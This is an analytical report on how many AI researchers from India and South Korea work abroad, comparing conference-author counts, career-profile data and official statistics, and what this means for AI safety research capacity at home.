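# Emigration of AI researchers from India and South Korea to Western labs, and its effect on AI safety research at home

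## Who counts as an emigrant researcher, and what is being asked

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers in the United States and Britain took their first degrees in other countries. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied authors at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine-learning conference. Its *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that 53 percent of top researchers worked outside the country of their first degree. More than half of that group came from China and India. Some emigrants work on AI safety, which means making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and understanding how they work inside.

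This movement raises three questions about India and South Korea. How many of their researchers work abroad, and how many of those work on safety? Do those who return start safety research groups? Does emigration limit safety research at universities and public institutes at home, or do shortages of money and computing power matter more? Japan, which sends few students to the United States for doctorates, is a useful comparison.

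The answers depend a good deal on who is counted. Published figures differ in how they define "Indian", "Korean" and "abroad", and in whether they measure numbers of people or movement between countries.

### The usual path

A typical emigrant researcher earns a bachelor's degree in computer science, engineering or mathematics at home, perhaps at one of the Indian Institutes of Technology or at KAIST, a South Korean science university. They then complete a doctorate at an American university, often with a summer or two of company internships, before getting a job offer from a lab. MacroPolo found that most foreign-educated researchers at American institutions had first come to the United States for graduate school.

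According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), India awards more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees than the United States does, and people without American citizenship earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded in the United States. *Top 40 countries or economies of origin of temporary visa holders*, from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, counts doctorates across all fields. In 2024, temporary visa holders from India earned 2,649 doctorates at American universities, those from South Korea earned 1,061 and those from Japan earned 138. Relative to their country's population, South Koreans earned more than ten times as many as Indians.

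People leave the path at every stage. Some take a job or start a doctorate at home after their first degree. Others finish their studies in America and return directly to a professorship or corporate laboratory at home. Those who want to stay need permission to work and, later, permanent residence, and a long wait can push them to leave. The Cato Institute has published an analysis of how tighter visa policies affect whether foreign science PhDs remain. Others stay in America but leave research for finance or a start-up, and are lost to the research workforce of both countries.

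Some researchers move abroad after completing a doctorate in Seoul or Bengaluru, and others move as established academics. The sociologist Gi-Wook Shin reports in Stanford APARC's *Without Securing Talent, Korea Has No Future* that 56 professors left Seoul National University for posts abroad over four years. Counting only people with doctorates would miss many who write papers and build models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium of AI statistics, finds that 42 percent of leading AI authors and inventors in the United States hold a doctorate, compared with 19 percent in India.

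### Four ways to assign a country

*Origin* means the country of a researcher's first university degree, unless a study uses birthplace or citizenship. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the undergraduate degree "a rough proxy for country of origin". The proxy is practical because researchers list their degrees on public web pages but seldom list their citizenship.

Lee Ji-won, a hypothetical researcher, was born in Chennai to Korean parents on a work posting and moved to Seoul at five. She studied at KAIST, earned her doctorate at an American university, joined a lab in San Francisco and eventually became an American citizen. She is South Korean by first degree, Indian by birthplace and American by citizenship, although a citizenship survey during graduate school would have recorded her as South Korean. Her surname is weak evidence of her origin, because Lee is a Korean, Chinese and English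 name.

The same confusion arises with Meta's Superintelligence Lab, launched in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that all 11 founding researchers were educated outside the United States and that seven were Chinese by birth. Britta Glennon, of the University of Pennsylvania, describes the 11 as immigrants who almost all held American PhDs. Both descriptions can be true only if Fortune meant first degrees. The team is nearly all American-trained if classified by doctorate but, on Fortune's account, entirely foreign-trained if classified by first degree.

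Surnames are a tempting way to identify ethnicity because every paper and patent carries them. William Kerr described the method in the Cleveland Fed's *U.S. Ethnic Scientists and Entrepreneurs* (2007). He matched inventors' names on American patents against a commercial marketing database that links names to ethnic groups, and used Census records to apportion names that several groups share, such as Lee. The method assigned 98 percent of inventors living in the United States to one of nine groups. As a check, Kerr ran it on people who filed from abroad, and it classified 99 percent of those in Japan as Japanese.

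That check tests ethnicity, though, not migration. Kerr says the method's main limitation is that it cannot distinguish first-generation immigrants from later generations. An engineer whose grandparents moved from Gujarat to New Jersey is classified the same way as one who arrived last year, so a surname count includes Indian Americans and Korean Americans as emigrants.

Counting emigrants by surname could produce a large error, because many people of Indian, Korean and Japanese descent in the US were born there. In 2023, 1.65 million of the 4.86 million people of Indian descent in the country were US-born, according to Pew Research Center's *Facts about Indians in the U.S.* The same was true of 810,000 of 1.83 million Koreans (Pew's *Korean population in the U.S., 2000-2023*) and 1.06 million of 1.39 million Japanese (Pew's *Facts about Japanese in the U.S.*). Six in ten US-born Indians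 are under 18 and too young to be writing conference papers. Among adults, about 18 percent of Indian Americans are US-born, against roughly 72 percent of Japanese Americans. These percentages don't apply directly to researchers, because immigrants are heavily over-represented among American scientists. Even so, a surname count of "Japanese emigrants" could easily consist largely of people who were born in the US.

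Counting emigrants by citizenship errs in the other direction, because it misses those who have naturalized. Pew finds that 51 percent of Indian immigrants in the United States have become citizens. A lab that reported how many Indian nationals it employs would leave out these long-settled staff, who are often the senior ones.

Using the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin also causes errors. A student who leaves Delhi at 18 for a bachelor's degree in Boston counts as American, and a Nepali who studies in Kharagpur counts as Indian. The first error is probably more common among AI researchers, which would make counts by first degree understate emigration from India and South Korea.

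The term "abroad" also needs a definition, because American companies run research offices in Asia. In a single study, MacroPolo assigned researchers to the country of their employer's headquarters for one chart and to the country where they were located for another. A graduate of an Indian university who works in an American company's Bengaluru office would count as an emigrant to the United States in the first chart but not in the second.

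### Stock, flow, retention and stay

Four measures recur in this literature, and commentators often quote one as if it were another. As an example, suppose 1,000 AI researchers come from a country of a million people. On 1 January, 600 of them work at home and 400 abroad. During the year, 50 leave and 20 return, and 40 foreign researchers move in. Of the original 1,000, 100 completed doctorates in the United States five years ago, and 80 of those still live there.

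| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | People from the country who are abroad at one moment | 400 in January, 430 in December |
| Net flow | Arrivals minus departures over a period | 60 − 50 = +10 |
| Retention rate | Share of researchers of a given origin who work in their country of origin | 60%, falling to 57% |
| Stay rate | Share of foreign graduates who still live in the country of study some years after the degree | 80% in the United States after five years |

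The country ends the year with ten more researchers than it started with, but its retention rate has fallen. The same figures could support a claim of brain gain or brain drain, because net flow includes foreigners who arrive and the retention rate does not.

Sources also use different units. Many give net flow per 10,000 people, which turns the +10 above into +0.1. Stanford HAI gives net flow as a number of people, using a 12-month rolling average, which doesn't adjust for a country's size. On that measure, India had the largest net outflow in 2025 of any country covered (the data exclude China), but it still had more AI authors and inventors than any of them except the United States.

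Retention rates and stay rates measure different groups, so a country can retain most of its researchers even if many of those who study in America stay there. South Korea keeps 77 percent of its top researchers, second only to the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). That rate covers everyone with a South Korean first degree who published at one AI conference, including the many who never left. NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026) estimates that half of the South Koreans who earned American doctorates in science and engineering were still in the United States about five years later, compared with 86 percent of Indians. The stay rate includes chemists and economists as well as computer scientists.

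A low stay rate doesn't imply a high rate of return, because graduates who leave the United States may move to a third country. NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) puts about 1,300 of 2,550 recent South Korean graduates outside the United States, but doesn't separate those in South Korea from those elsewhere. A *returnee* is someone who studied or worked in research abroad for at least a year and then took a post in the country of origin. A Korean who moves from California to London no longer counts as staying in the United States but is still an emigrant.

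### Labs, safety teams and institutes

Emigrants in AI work for several kinds of employer. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A *safety team* is a group within a lab or public institute that mainly does safety research. A public AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and advises officials on their risks; Britain founded the first in 2023. Universities and non-profit organisations also do safety research. Working at a frontier lab therefore doesn't mean that someone works on safety, and many safety researchers have never worked at one.

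Most of the available statistics cover AI researchers in general, and safety researchers may not follow the same pattern. Perhaps 600 people in the world worked full-time on technical safety research in 2025, whereas NeurIPS alone had 25,677 authors that year. The Carnegie Endowment describes the conference's authors as people who improve model capabilities, make computation more efficient, and adapt or compress existing models. That description does not include safety research, though some authors certainly work on it.

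The total number of emigrant AI researchers doesn't show how many work on safety. Suppose 2,000 AI researchers of Indian origin work in the West. India would have 20 safety researchers abroad if 1 percent of them work on safety, and 100 if 5 percent do. The field is also so small that losing a few people matters a great deal. If the only two professors in a country who supervise safety theses take jobs in London, the national retention rate will barely change, but students at home will have no one to supervise their work on safety.

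General counts are still useful because safety researchers come out of the same university departments as other machine-learning researchers and need the same graphics processors. A country that loses most of its machine-learning graduates has fewer people who could turn to safety, though general counts don't measure how many of those who left would have done so.

### Drain or circulation

*Brain drain* is emigration of skilled people that leaves the home country with less skill or knowledge than it would otherwise have. The claim is hard to test because it requires comparing the country with how it would be if its graduates had no prospect of leaving. Fewer students might then have chosen the subject, a possibility that economists have included in formal models, so departures alone do not establish a drain.

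*Brain circulation* is movement in which emigrants send back knowledge, contacts or money, or return themselves. For example, Kerr found in patent data that inventors abroad cite inventors of their own ethnicity in the United States more often than other inventors there, even within the same technical field, and that the effect is strongest soon after an invention.

Shin thinks the choice between brain drain and brain gain is too crude. He compares a country's talent policy to an investment portfolio with four holdings: "brain train" (educating people at home), "brain gain" (attracting foreigners), "brain circulation" (emigrants coming back) and "brain linkage" (emigrants helping from abroad). His use of "circulation" is narrower than usual because it covers only people who return. He says India has relied on linkage and treats its emigrants as a "brain bank". South Korea relied more on returnees,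 and Shin now warns of a "new brain drain" there. Japan built its economy on people it had trained itself, and he argues that this made it less competitive internationally, which would mean that keeping researchers at home also has drawbacks.

In safety research, someone who sees emigration as a drain will think of a student in Kanpur who can find nobody there to supervise a thesis on how language models work inside. Someone who sees circulation will think of the emigrant in San Francisco who advises that student by video call and later helps her find a grant. How often emigrants give this kind of help depends partly on their employers. Kerr's inventors learned from patents, which anyone can read, while a researcher at a frontier lab can pass on only what the company lets her publish or discuss.

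## Counts of authors at a leading AI conference

Most headline figures on where AI researchers end up come from the author lists of NeurIPS. The conference publishes author names for every accepted paper and rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so its authors are a convenient but imperfect sample of the field's stronger researchers. MacroPolo counted them for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment, continued the series with the 2025 conference. The Economist separately counted authors at the 2025 conference using MacroPolo's method.

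### How the count works

An analyst takes all authors with accepted papers, or a sample of them, and looks up where each one earned their first degree, went to graduate school and works now. A doctoral student counts as working at their university.

The results go into a grid, with the country of first degree down the side and the country of workplace along the top. South Korea's row counts authors who took their first degree there, and its column counts authors who work there. The cell where the two cross counts authors who fit both descriptions, and dividing it by the row total gives the retention rate. Subtracting the row total from the column total gives the country's net gain or loss.

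That last number compares where people took their first degrees with where they are now, so someone who left Daejeon in 1998 counts the same as someone who left last spring. Carnegie China reports it as a gain or loss "in 2025", which makes it look like one year's migration. Yearly arrivals and departures have to come from other data, such as career profiles.

### The 2019 and 2022 editions

MacroPolo's first edition sampled 675 authors from the 1,428 papers accepted in 2019. American institutions employed 59 percent of them and Chinese institutions 11 percent. China Banking News reported that 29 percent came originally from China, 20 percent from the United States, 18 percent from Europe and 8 percent from India. It listed eight origins, the smallest with 3 percent, and South Korea was not among them.

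India therefore supplied more of these authors than any country except China and the United States, but hardly any of them worked in India. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which covers the 2022 conference, reports that nearly all the Indian researchers in the 2019 sample had gone abroad. In the 2022 sample, one-fifth worked in India. MacroPolo compared this with China, where a growing AI industry was employing more of the country's graduates.

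Eight percent of 675 is only 54 people. In a group that small, five or six people changing jobs can move the retention rate by ten points, so the rise from almost nothing to one-fifth is better evidence that retention increased than of how much it increased. A 2019 rate for South Korea would have been based on perhaps 20 people.

The 2022 edition also found that the share of researchers working outside their country of origin had fallen by 13 points, to 42 percent. Some of that fall came from Chinese graduates, who grew from 29 to 47 percent of authors and were increasingly staying in China. The worldwide share would therefore have dropped even if Indians and Koreans had moved as before.

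### The 2025 count

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, with 25,677 authors. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang analysed 10,280 of these authors, or 40 percent, for their Carnegie China study. Stan (2026) explains in *More elite AI researchers now work in China than in the US* that the records came from OpenReview, the platform where authors submit papers and enter their own career histories. Ma and Yang used AI coding tools to process these histories and had people check the results.

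The study found that China now employs 41 percent of the authors, against 34 percent for the United States. Three years earlier, the United States led by 46 percent to 27. According to Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean-language report on the study, South Korea's share of authors by origin rose from 4.8 percent in 2022 to 5.7 percent in 2025, while India's fell from 6.2 percent to 4 percent.

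India's share of authors has halved since 2019, but the conference now accepts four times as many papers. If the number of authors per paper has stayed about the same, roughly twice as many people with Indian first degrees published there in 2025 as in 2019.

The surge in Chinese authors lowers every other country's share. Excluding Chinese graduates, Indians made up 11.5 percent of the remaining authors in 2022 and 9.4 percent in 2025, while Koreans rose from 8.9 percent to 13.4 percent. By this measure, India's share still fell, but by less than in the raw figures, and South Korea's rose by more.

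Judging from Herald Economy's figures, the 2022 comparison sample included about 3,150 authors. If both samples were random, the margin of error on either country's change would be about 0.9 points. India's fall of 2.2 points is well outside that margin, while South Korea's rise of 0.9 points about equals it. The true margins are wider because co-authors tend to work in the same country, so they aren't independent draws.

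The 2025 sample consists of authors whose undergraduate and graduate histories Carnegie China could trace in full, whereas the previous edition drew authors at random. The 2025 study therefore excluded anyone who listed a doctorate on OpenReview but left out a bachelor's degree. If Koreans at home fill in their profiles more carefully than those abroad, the study will overstate South Korea's retention rate.

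The Economist's count offers a partial check, because it started from a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. The Economist found that 68 percent of those with Chinese first degrees had remained in China, almost the same as Carnegie China's 69 percent. The two agree less well on other figures. The Economist found that half of all authors had earned their first degrees in China, while Carnegie China found that 57 percent had. In The Economist's count, 37 percent of authors worked for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones. The Economist did not publish a retention rate for South Korea.

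Sources differ even on the 2022 figures. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give American institutions 42 percent of that year's authors, four points below Carnegie China's figure for the same conference. Different treatment of incomplete records could produce such a gap. This is another reason to treat small changes between editions, including South Korea's, with some caution.

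### South Korea keeps most of its researchers and still loses some

South Korea is a net exporter of about 99 researchers, although it retains 77.2 percent of its own. Koreans made up 5.7 percent of 10,280 authors, or about 586 people, of whom about 452 worked in South Korea and about 134 worked abroad. Herald Economy reports that 487 authors worked in South Korea in total, so only about 35 of them had taken their first degree elsewhere.

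The same arithmetic works for China and the United States, where the study's own totals provide a check.

| Authors at NeurIPS 2025 | South Korea | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from the country | about 586 | 5,903 | about 1,369 |
| Of these, working there | about 452 | 4,056 | 1,214 |
| Of these, working elsewhere | about 134 | 1,847 | 155 |
| Came from other countries | about 35 | 118 | 2,300 |
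| All authors working there | 487 | 4,174 | 3,514 |
| Net gain or loss | about −99 | −1,729 | +2,145 |
| Retention rate | 77.2% | 68.7% | 88.7% |

The net figures for China and the United States match those Carnegie China published. The Korean figures are slightly imprecise because 5.7 percent is rounded and could mean anywhere from 581 to 591 people, but the net loss is between 94 and 104 across that range.

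South Korea loses about 17 percent of the researchers it produces, compared with 29 percent for China. People with first degrees from other countries make up 7 percent of authors in South Korea and 3 percent in China, compared with 65 percent in the United States. The United States also loses a few of its graduates, but it takes in about fifteen people for each one who leaves, while South Korea takes in about one for every four who leave.

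Some of the 35 arrivals are probably Koreans who earned a bachelor's degree abroad and came home. If researchers were counted by citizenship, these returnees would no longer offset departures, and Koreans who earned their bachelor's degree abroad and stayed there would count as departures. South Korea's net loss by citizenship is therefore probably larger than 99.

If the other 60 percent of authors resembled those in the sample, about 335 researchers of Korean origin at the 2025 conference would be working abroad. This rough estimate covers only one year's authors, so it leaves out Koreans who published at NeurIPS in 2023 but not in 2025.

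The retention rate also combines people who never left with people who came back. That distinction matters a great deal when asking whether returnees start research groups. The grid could be used to separate the two groups because its records include graduate school, and The Economist did this for China. In 2019, 12 percent of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned to China, and by 2025, 28 percent had. A Korean version would show how many of the 452 have worked or studied in the labs and universities that emigrants go to.

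KAIST rose from 15th in 2022 to third in 2025 in the study's ranking of institutions. The ranking must go by where authors work, since Google came first in 2022 and awards no degrees, though Carnegie China describes it as a ranking of which institutions produce talent. KAIST's rise therefore means that many more authors were working or studying there when they published.

### India and Japan

Carnegie China's written findings give retention rates for the United States, South Korea, China and Europe, but not for India or Japan. Ma and Yang add that no Indian institution made the top ranking in 2022 or 2025, and that "the share of Indian talent working in the United States fell as well." This could mean that Indians now make up a smaller part of America's AI researchers, which would follow from the growth in Chinese authors alone. It could also mean that fewer Indian graduates end up in America,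 which would suggest that emigration to the United States has weakened.

Other counts give a rough idea of how few authors work in India. Herald Economy's ranked list of the main places where authors work ends with Singapore, at 271 authors, and includes neither India nor Japan. The Economist also counted lead authors on 2025 papers by the country where they worked, and found 244 in South Korea. That is about 4 percent of the total, close to South Korea's 4.7 percent of all authors in the Carnegie China study. Online copies of The Economist's chart seem to give Japan 76 lead authors and India 28. These copies print the country names and the numbers as separate lists, so the pairing is uncertain, and both figures need checking against the original.

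If the count of 28 is right, India and South Korea differ sharply. India would have about 0.5 percent of lead authors, while 4 percent of the authors in the Carnegie China sample took their first degree there. If lead authors are distributed across countries much as other authors are, India could be retaining at most one in eight of its researchers. That would be below the one-fifth that MacroPolo found in 2022, though the two figures come from different methods and the newer one is based on very few people.

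A count of 76 lead authors for Japan would be less than a third of South Korea's, though Japan has more than twice the population. Low emigration alone can't give a country many researchers at the top conference. Without a count of authors with first degrees from Japanese universities, there is no way to tell how much of Japan's small presence is due to emigration and how much to having few such researchers to begin with.

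### The claim that 2 percent of Indian researchers stay

According to one claim, 80 percent of India's top AI researchers go to the United States and 2 percent stay in India. The claim seems to come from *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a website with MacroPolo's name in its address and data labeled "Version 3.0". These figures can't be relied on as current.

The site's sample can't match its methodology, which describes a sample of every author of the 9,087 papers accepted at three large conferences. The sample contains only 4,622 people, or about one for every two papers. NeurIPS alone had more than four authors per paper in 2025.

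The Chinese figures are even harder to believe. According to the site, 11 percent of China-educated researchers remain in China, down from 16 percent in 2019. The share was 34 percent in MacroPolo's own 2019 edition, and 68 and 69 percent in the two independent counts of the 2025 conference. The site also gives 59 percent as the share of elite researchers employed by American institutions, which was correct in 2019 but is far above every count since. Carnegie China, which says MacroPolo ceased operations in 2025, labels its own study version 3.0.

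The figure of 80 percent may be left over from the first edition, when it was about right. Sheehan and Zhuang report that Indians made up 11 percent of the researchers at American institutions in 2019, and those institutions employed 59 percent of the sample, so Indians at American institutions were about 6.5 percent of the sample. Indians were 8 percent of the sample overall, which means roughly four in five of them worked for American institutions. A stay rate of 2 percent would also fit MacroPolo's remark that nearly all the Indian researchers had gone abroad, but in a group of about 54 people it would mean that only one had stayed. By 2022 MacroPolo was reporting a stay rate ten times as high.

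### What the counts miss

Doctoral students are the main reason to doubt a high retention rate. A second-year student at KAIST with a NeurIPS paper counts as a Korean who stayed, although she may leave for California as soon as she graduates. If half of the 452 Koreans at home are students and a quarter of those students later emigrate, South Korea's retention rate would fall from 77 to about 67 percent. Some Korean students now in America will go home, which would push the rate back up.

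Fast growth makes this problem worse because it fills the sample with young researchers. China AI Atlas, a website that maps Chinese AI researchers from their OpenReview profiles, estimates that 164 of them finished doctorates in 2015 and 1,480 in 2025. Many of the recent graduates have not yet had to choose between staying abroad and returning, while a good number of the earlier ones have returned. A snapshot made up mostly of people early in their careers can therefore understate both future departures from home and future returns from abroad, and these errors don't necessarily cancel out.

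Secrecy at frontier labs distorts the count more predictably. The Economist notes that America's leading researchers increasingly work in labs that keep their findings secret. An Indian engineer who trains models at such a company may publish nothing for years and so drop out of the NeurIPS sample, while her former classmate at a university in Bengaluru stays in it. The more emigrants work for secretive employers, the higher their home country's retention rate will appear. If 50 Korean researchers of the same standing worked abroad without publishing, counting them would lower South Korea's rate from 77 percent to 71.

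Ma and Yang defend using a single conference on the grounds that counting the same event each time makes the years comparable and captures the people most likely to advance the technology. But researchers' reasons for submitting vary between countries. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, which gives them a stronger incentive to submit. If that incentive grows, India's share of authors falls even if no Indian researchers change jobs or countries.

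None of these studies sorts authors by subject, so they don't show how many of the 134 Koreans abroad work on safety. The papers are public, so someone could label those about safety and fill in the same grid for their authors alone. This would be manageable for a conference with 5,823 papers, and would replace a good deal of guesswork about how far general figures apply to safety.

### Following the same people over time

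Matt Sheehan, who worked on MacroPolo's first edition, and Sophie Zhuang got around some of these limits by tracking researchers from the 2019 sample. They picked out the 100 with first degrees from China who had been working or studying at American institutions, and in 2025 they looked up where each one worked.

Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to institutions in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. Many had moved from universities into industry during the six years.

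The follow-up captured career choices that a new snapshot would miss. By 2025, most students in the original sample had graduated and decided where to work. People who had joined secretive companies still counted, because the follow-up depended on finding their employer, not a recent paper. A falling Chinese presence in America could mean that researchers were leaving or that fewer were arriving. The follow-up showed that most of the Chinese researchers already there had stayed, while the later NeurIPS counts suggested that fewer new ones were coming.

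The ten who returned were prominent. Five became professors at leading Chinese universities, two founded companies and two took senior posts at large technology firms. One founder, Yang Zhilin, had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He started Moonshot AI in 2023, and it has since raised more than a billion dollars. A count of returnees would give him the same weight as someone who took a junior post.

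The same design would suit India and South Korea, but the original sample contains about 44 Indians at American institutions and perhaps a dozen Koreans, too few to say much about who returns. An analyst would need to use the full author list for 2019 or 2022, find everyone with an Indian or Korean first degree who was then working in the United States or Britain, and look up their current jobs. For those who went home, the analyst would also record whether they lead a group, what it studies and whether any of its work concerns safety.

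Even then, the number of returnees might be small. If the 134 Koreans abroad in the 2025 sample went home at the same rate as Sheehan and Zhuang's Chinese researchers, about 13 would be back in South Korea by 2031, and six or seven of them would be professors. The real number could well be higher, since Koreans with American doctorates leave the United States much more often than Chinese graduates do. But few machine-learning researchers start a safety group, so a follow-up of this size might include no one who had.

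## Career profiles and official statistics

Unlike conference papers, online career profiles cover people who don't publish and give dates for every job, so analysts can count departures and returns each year. Three companies supply most of the figures for India and South Korea: LinkedIn; Zeki, which tracks AI researchers and inventors; and Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data largely from LinkedIn's public pages. For people who earned doctorates in the United States, analysts can check the profile data against official statistics, which don't depend on people updating their profiles.

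### How a job history becomes a move

LinkedIn records a migration when a member changes the location on their profile, for example from Paris to London. According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a member counts as AI talent if they list at least two AI engineering skills or have held an AI job, such as data scientist or machine learning engineer. LinkedIn subtracts the number of these people who leave a country from the number who arrive, divides by all the country's LinkedIn members and multiplies by 10,000. The denominator includes members in every occupation, so the result isn't the share of a country's AI workers who left.

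Zeki looks for people who have produced something, such as a paper, a data set or a model, which gives a much smaller group than LinkedIn's. It assigns each person to a country for each year based on the location of their job that year.

Both methods handle students badly, although most emigrant researchers leave as students. For example, a woman who goes straight from a bachelor's degree in Delhi to a doctorate in Pittsburgh has no Indian job in her history, so she would probably enter Zeki's data as an American researcher who had never moved. LinkedIn's data would show her move only if she already had a profile that placed her in India.

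### India's outflow and its units

Using Zeki's data, Stanford HAI puts the number of AI authors and inventors in India at 50,460 in 2025, behind the United States (220,520) and just ahead of Germany (48,520). Japan had 6,280 and South Korea 5,960. Relative to population, the order of the three Asian countries reverses, with roughly 12 per 100,000 people in South Korea, 5 in Japan and 3 or 4 in India. The Indian group is also less academic, with 34 percent having a bachelor's degree as their recorded level of education, compared with 10 percent in South Korea and 7 percent in Japan.

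India's net flow for 2025 was −16.9, the largest outflow in the data. ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) gives this number without a unit, so readers could mistake it for a percentage or a rate. The label on Stanford HAI's chart describes it as a number of people, averaged over 12 months, but doesn't specify whether the underlying counts are monthly or yearly.

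The chart's values appear to be averages of twelve monthly headcounts, since each is a whole number of twelfths. India's −16.92 is −203 divided by 12, and South Korea's −1.75 is −21 divided by 12. If so, India had a net loss of about 203 people over the year.

| Country | Authors and inventors, 2025 | Net flow as printed | Implied people per year | Share of the country's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
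| Singapore | 6,610 | −2.58 | −31 | −0.47% |
| Israel | 5,190 | −1.92 | −23 | −0.44% |
| India | 50,460 | −16.92 | −203 | −0.40% |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −1.75 | −21 | −0.35% |
| Japan | 6,280 | 0.00 | 0 | 0% |
| United States | 220,520 | +26.00 | +312 | +0.14% |

India's outflow is the largest mainly because India has so many authors and inventors. Singapore and Israel lose a larger share of theirs, and South Korea loses nearly as large a share as India. None of these shares is large. At 0.4 percent a year, India would take more than a decade to lose 5 percent of its authors and inventors, even if it trained no new ones.

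Net flow doesn't measure how many people left, so the figure can't support ThePrint's further claim that India sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country. Japan's net flow of zero is ambiguous for the same reason. Hardly anyone may have moved in or out, or a few hundred people may have moved each way.

Zeki's count of 203 departures probably looks so low because it misses people who leave as students. Indians on temporary visas earned 2,649 American doctorates in 2024 alone, and most Indians with such degrees stay in the United States. Only some of them work on AI, but those who do are likely to be missing from the count for the reason given above.

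### A fall that may be partly an artefact

Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. The American net inflow peaked at 324.6 in 2022, or about 3,900 people a year if that figure is monthly, and fell to 26.0 in 2025.

India's outflow also seems to have shrunk. The vertical axis of its chart runs down to −350, while the axis for nearly every other country stops at −40, so India must once have lost far more people than it did in 2025. This would explain why the index, as quoted by ThePrint, describes India as "transitioning from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent", although the 2025 figure of −16.9 is still an outflow.

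The drop may be smaller than it looks, because people who change jobs often wait months to update their profiles, which tends to make the count for the most recent year too low. Zeki uses a 12-month average to deal with this, but averaging smooths the series without adding the missing moves. Visa policy and weaker hiring could also have reduced moves to the United States in 2025. Later editions should show how much of the fall remains once people have updated their profiles.

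### What LinkedIn's own figures add

India's losses look heavier in LinkedIn's data, which Stanford HAI publishes for 50 countries and territories. India had a net outflow of 1.28 people per 10,000 members, and only Hungary and Slovakia had larger ones. South Korea lost 0.35 per 10,000, which places it 31st among the 36 OECD members covered, a group that doesn't include Japan. The year of these values is uncertain, because the same chapter gives the United States a net inflow of 1.22 for 2025 in one chart and 0.92 in another.

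These figures can be converted into losses per AI worker by dividing them by the share of members LinkedIn counts as AI talent, which is 1.01 percent in India and 1.05 percent in South Korea. This gives an annual net loss of about 1.3 percent of India's AI talent and 0.3 percent of South Korea's. The South Korean result agrees well with Zeki's, but the Indian result is three times as high as Zeki's.

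One possible reason is that Indian data scientists and software engineers emigrate at a higher rate than Indian authors and inventors. Another is LinkedIn's limited coverage of India. The OECD's AI statistics site normally includes a country only if LinkedIn covers at least 40 percent of its labour force. The site's methodological note, *LinkedIn data*, explains that India falls short of this but is included because of its growing economic importance. Indians who keep an English-language profile are probably more likely than other Indian professionals to be looking for work abroad, which would make the outflow seem larger than it is.

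The definitions matter even more for absolute numbers. If a tenth of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion members were in India, a rate of 1.28 per 10,000 would be about 16,600 people a year, some eighty times Zeki's figure. "The number of AI professionals leaving India" therefore depends on which of these two groups one counts.

Which country looks stronger depends on how broadly a source defines AI work. interface's *Talent in, talent out*, which uses Revelio profiles from September 2025, describes a "US-India duopoly in volume" in AI talent. Zeki gives India more than eight times as many authors and inventors as South Korea. Yet The Economist's count of lead authors at the NeurIPS conference appears to give South Korea almost nine times as many as India. India has a very large AI workforce, but very few researchers working in India publish at the most selective conference. Safety research needs people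 from both groups, but supervisors who could start a research group are more likely to come from those who publish at that conference.

### The Bank of Korea study

South Korea's central bank published a study of AI workers in December 2025. Suh, Han and Oh (2025), in *Labor Market and Job Mobility of AI Professionals*, used more than 10 million job records from Revelio's database, covering about 1.1 million people who had worked in South Korea at some point between 2010 and 2024. They classed as AI workers anyone with at least one skill from a list of core AI skills. The Korea Times' *Korea sees brain drain of AI talent amid low wage premium* (2025) mentions big data, cloud computing and deep learning among these skills. This definition is broad, since someone who manages cloud servers might qualify without ever having trained a model.

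By this measure, South Korea had about 57,000 AI workers in 2024, up from 27,000 in 2010 (Seo, 2025, *Low pay for AI talent is driving skilled workers overseas, BOK warns*). Of these workers, 58 percent held a master's degree or doctorate, and 64 percent had studied engineering. The Korea Times describes the total as well below that of the United States (780,000), Britain (110,000) and France (70,000). But France has a larger population, and South Korea has slightly more AI workers per head.

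Another 11,000 or so were working abroad, 6,300 of them in the United States. Asia Business Daily's *They Might All Be Lost Abroad* (2025) puts this at 16 percent of the country's AI professionals, about 6 percentage points higher than for other workers. The percentage makes sense only if the 11,000 are in addition to the 57,000, because 11,000 is 16 percent of 68,000 but 19 percent of 57,000.

The study found a net outflow in every year from 2010 to 2024 except 2020, when the pandemic closed borders. But few workers move each year. Among AI workers who changed jobs in 2024, 1.4 percent moved abroad, compared with 0.8 percent of other job changers. At that pace, a group of 11,000 takes many years to build up.

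Suh and colleagues report in their summary that AI workers are 27 percentage points more likely to work abroad than similar workers without AI skills, and Asia Business Daily repeats the figure. The figure is hard to accept as it stands, because only 16 percent of AI workers are abroad in total, so the comparison group would need a probability below zero. It would be plausible if it meant 27 percent more likely.

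#### Who is in the 11,000

The study covers people who have worked in South Korea, whether or not they come from there. It would miss a KAIST graduate who went straight to an American doctorate and then to a lab in San Francisco without ever holding a Korean job. Since LinkedIn profiles don't list citizenship, it could well count an Indian engineer who spent two years in Seoul and then went home to Bengaluru as a Korean loss. Missing such graduates is the more serious problem when studying frontier labs, because so many of their researchers arrived through graduate school.

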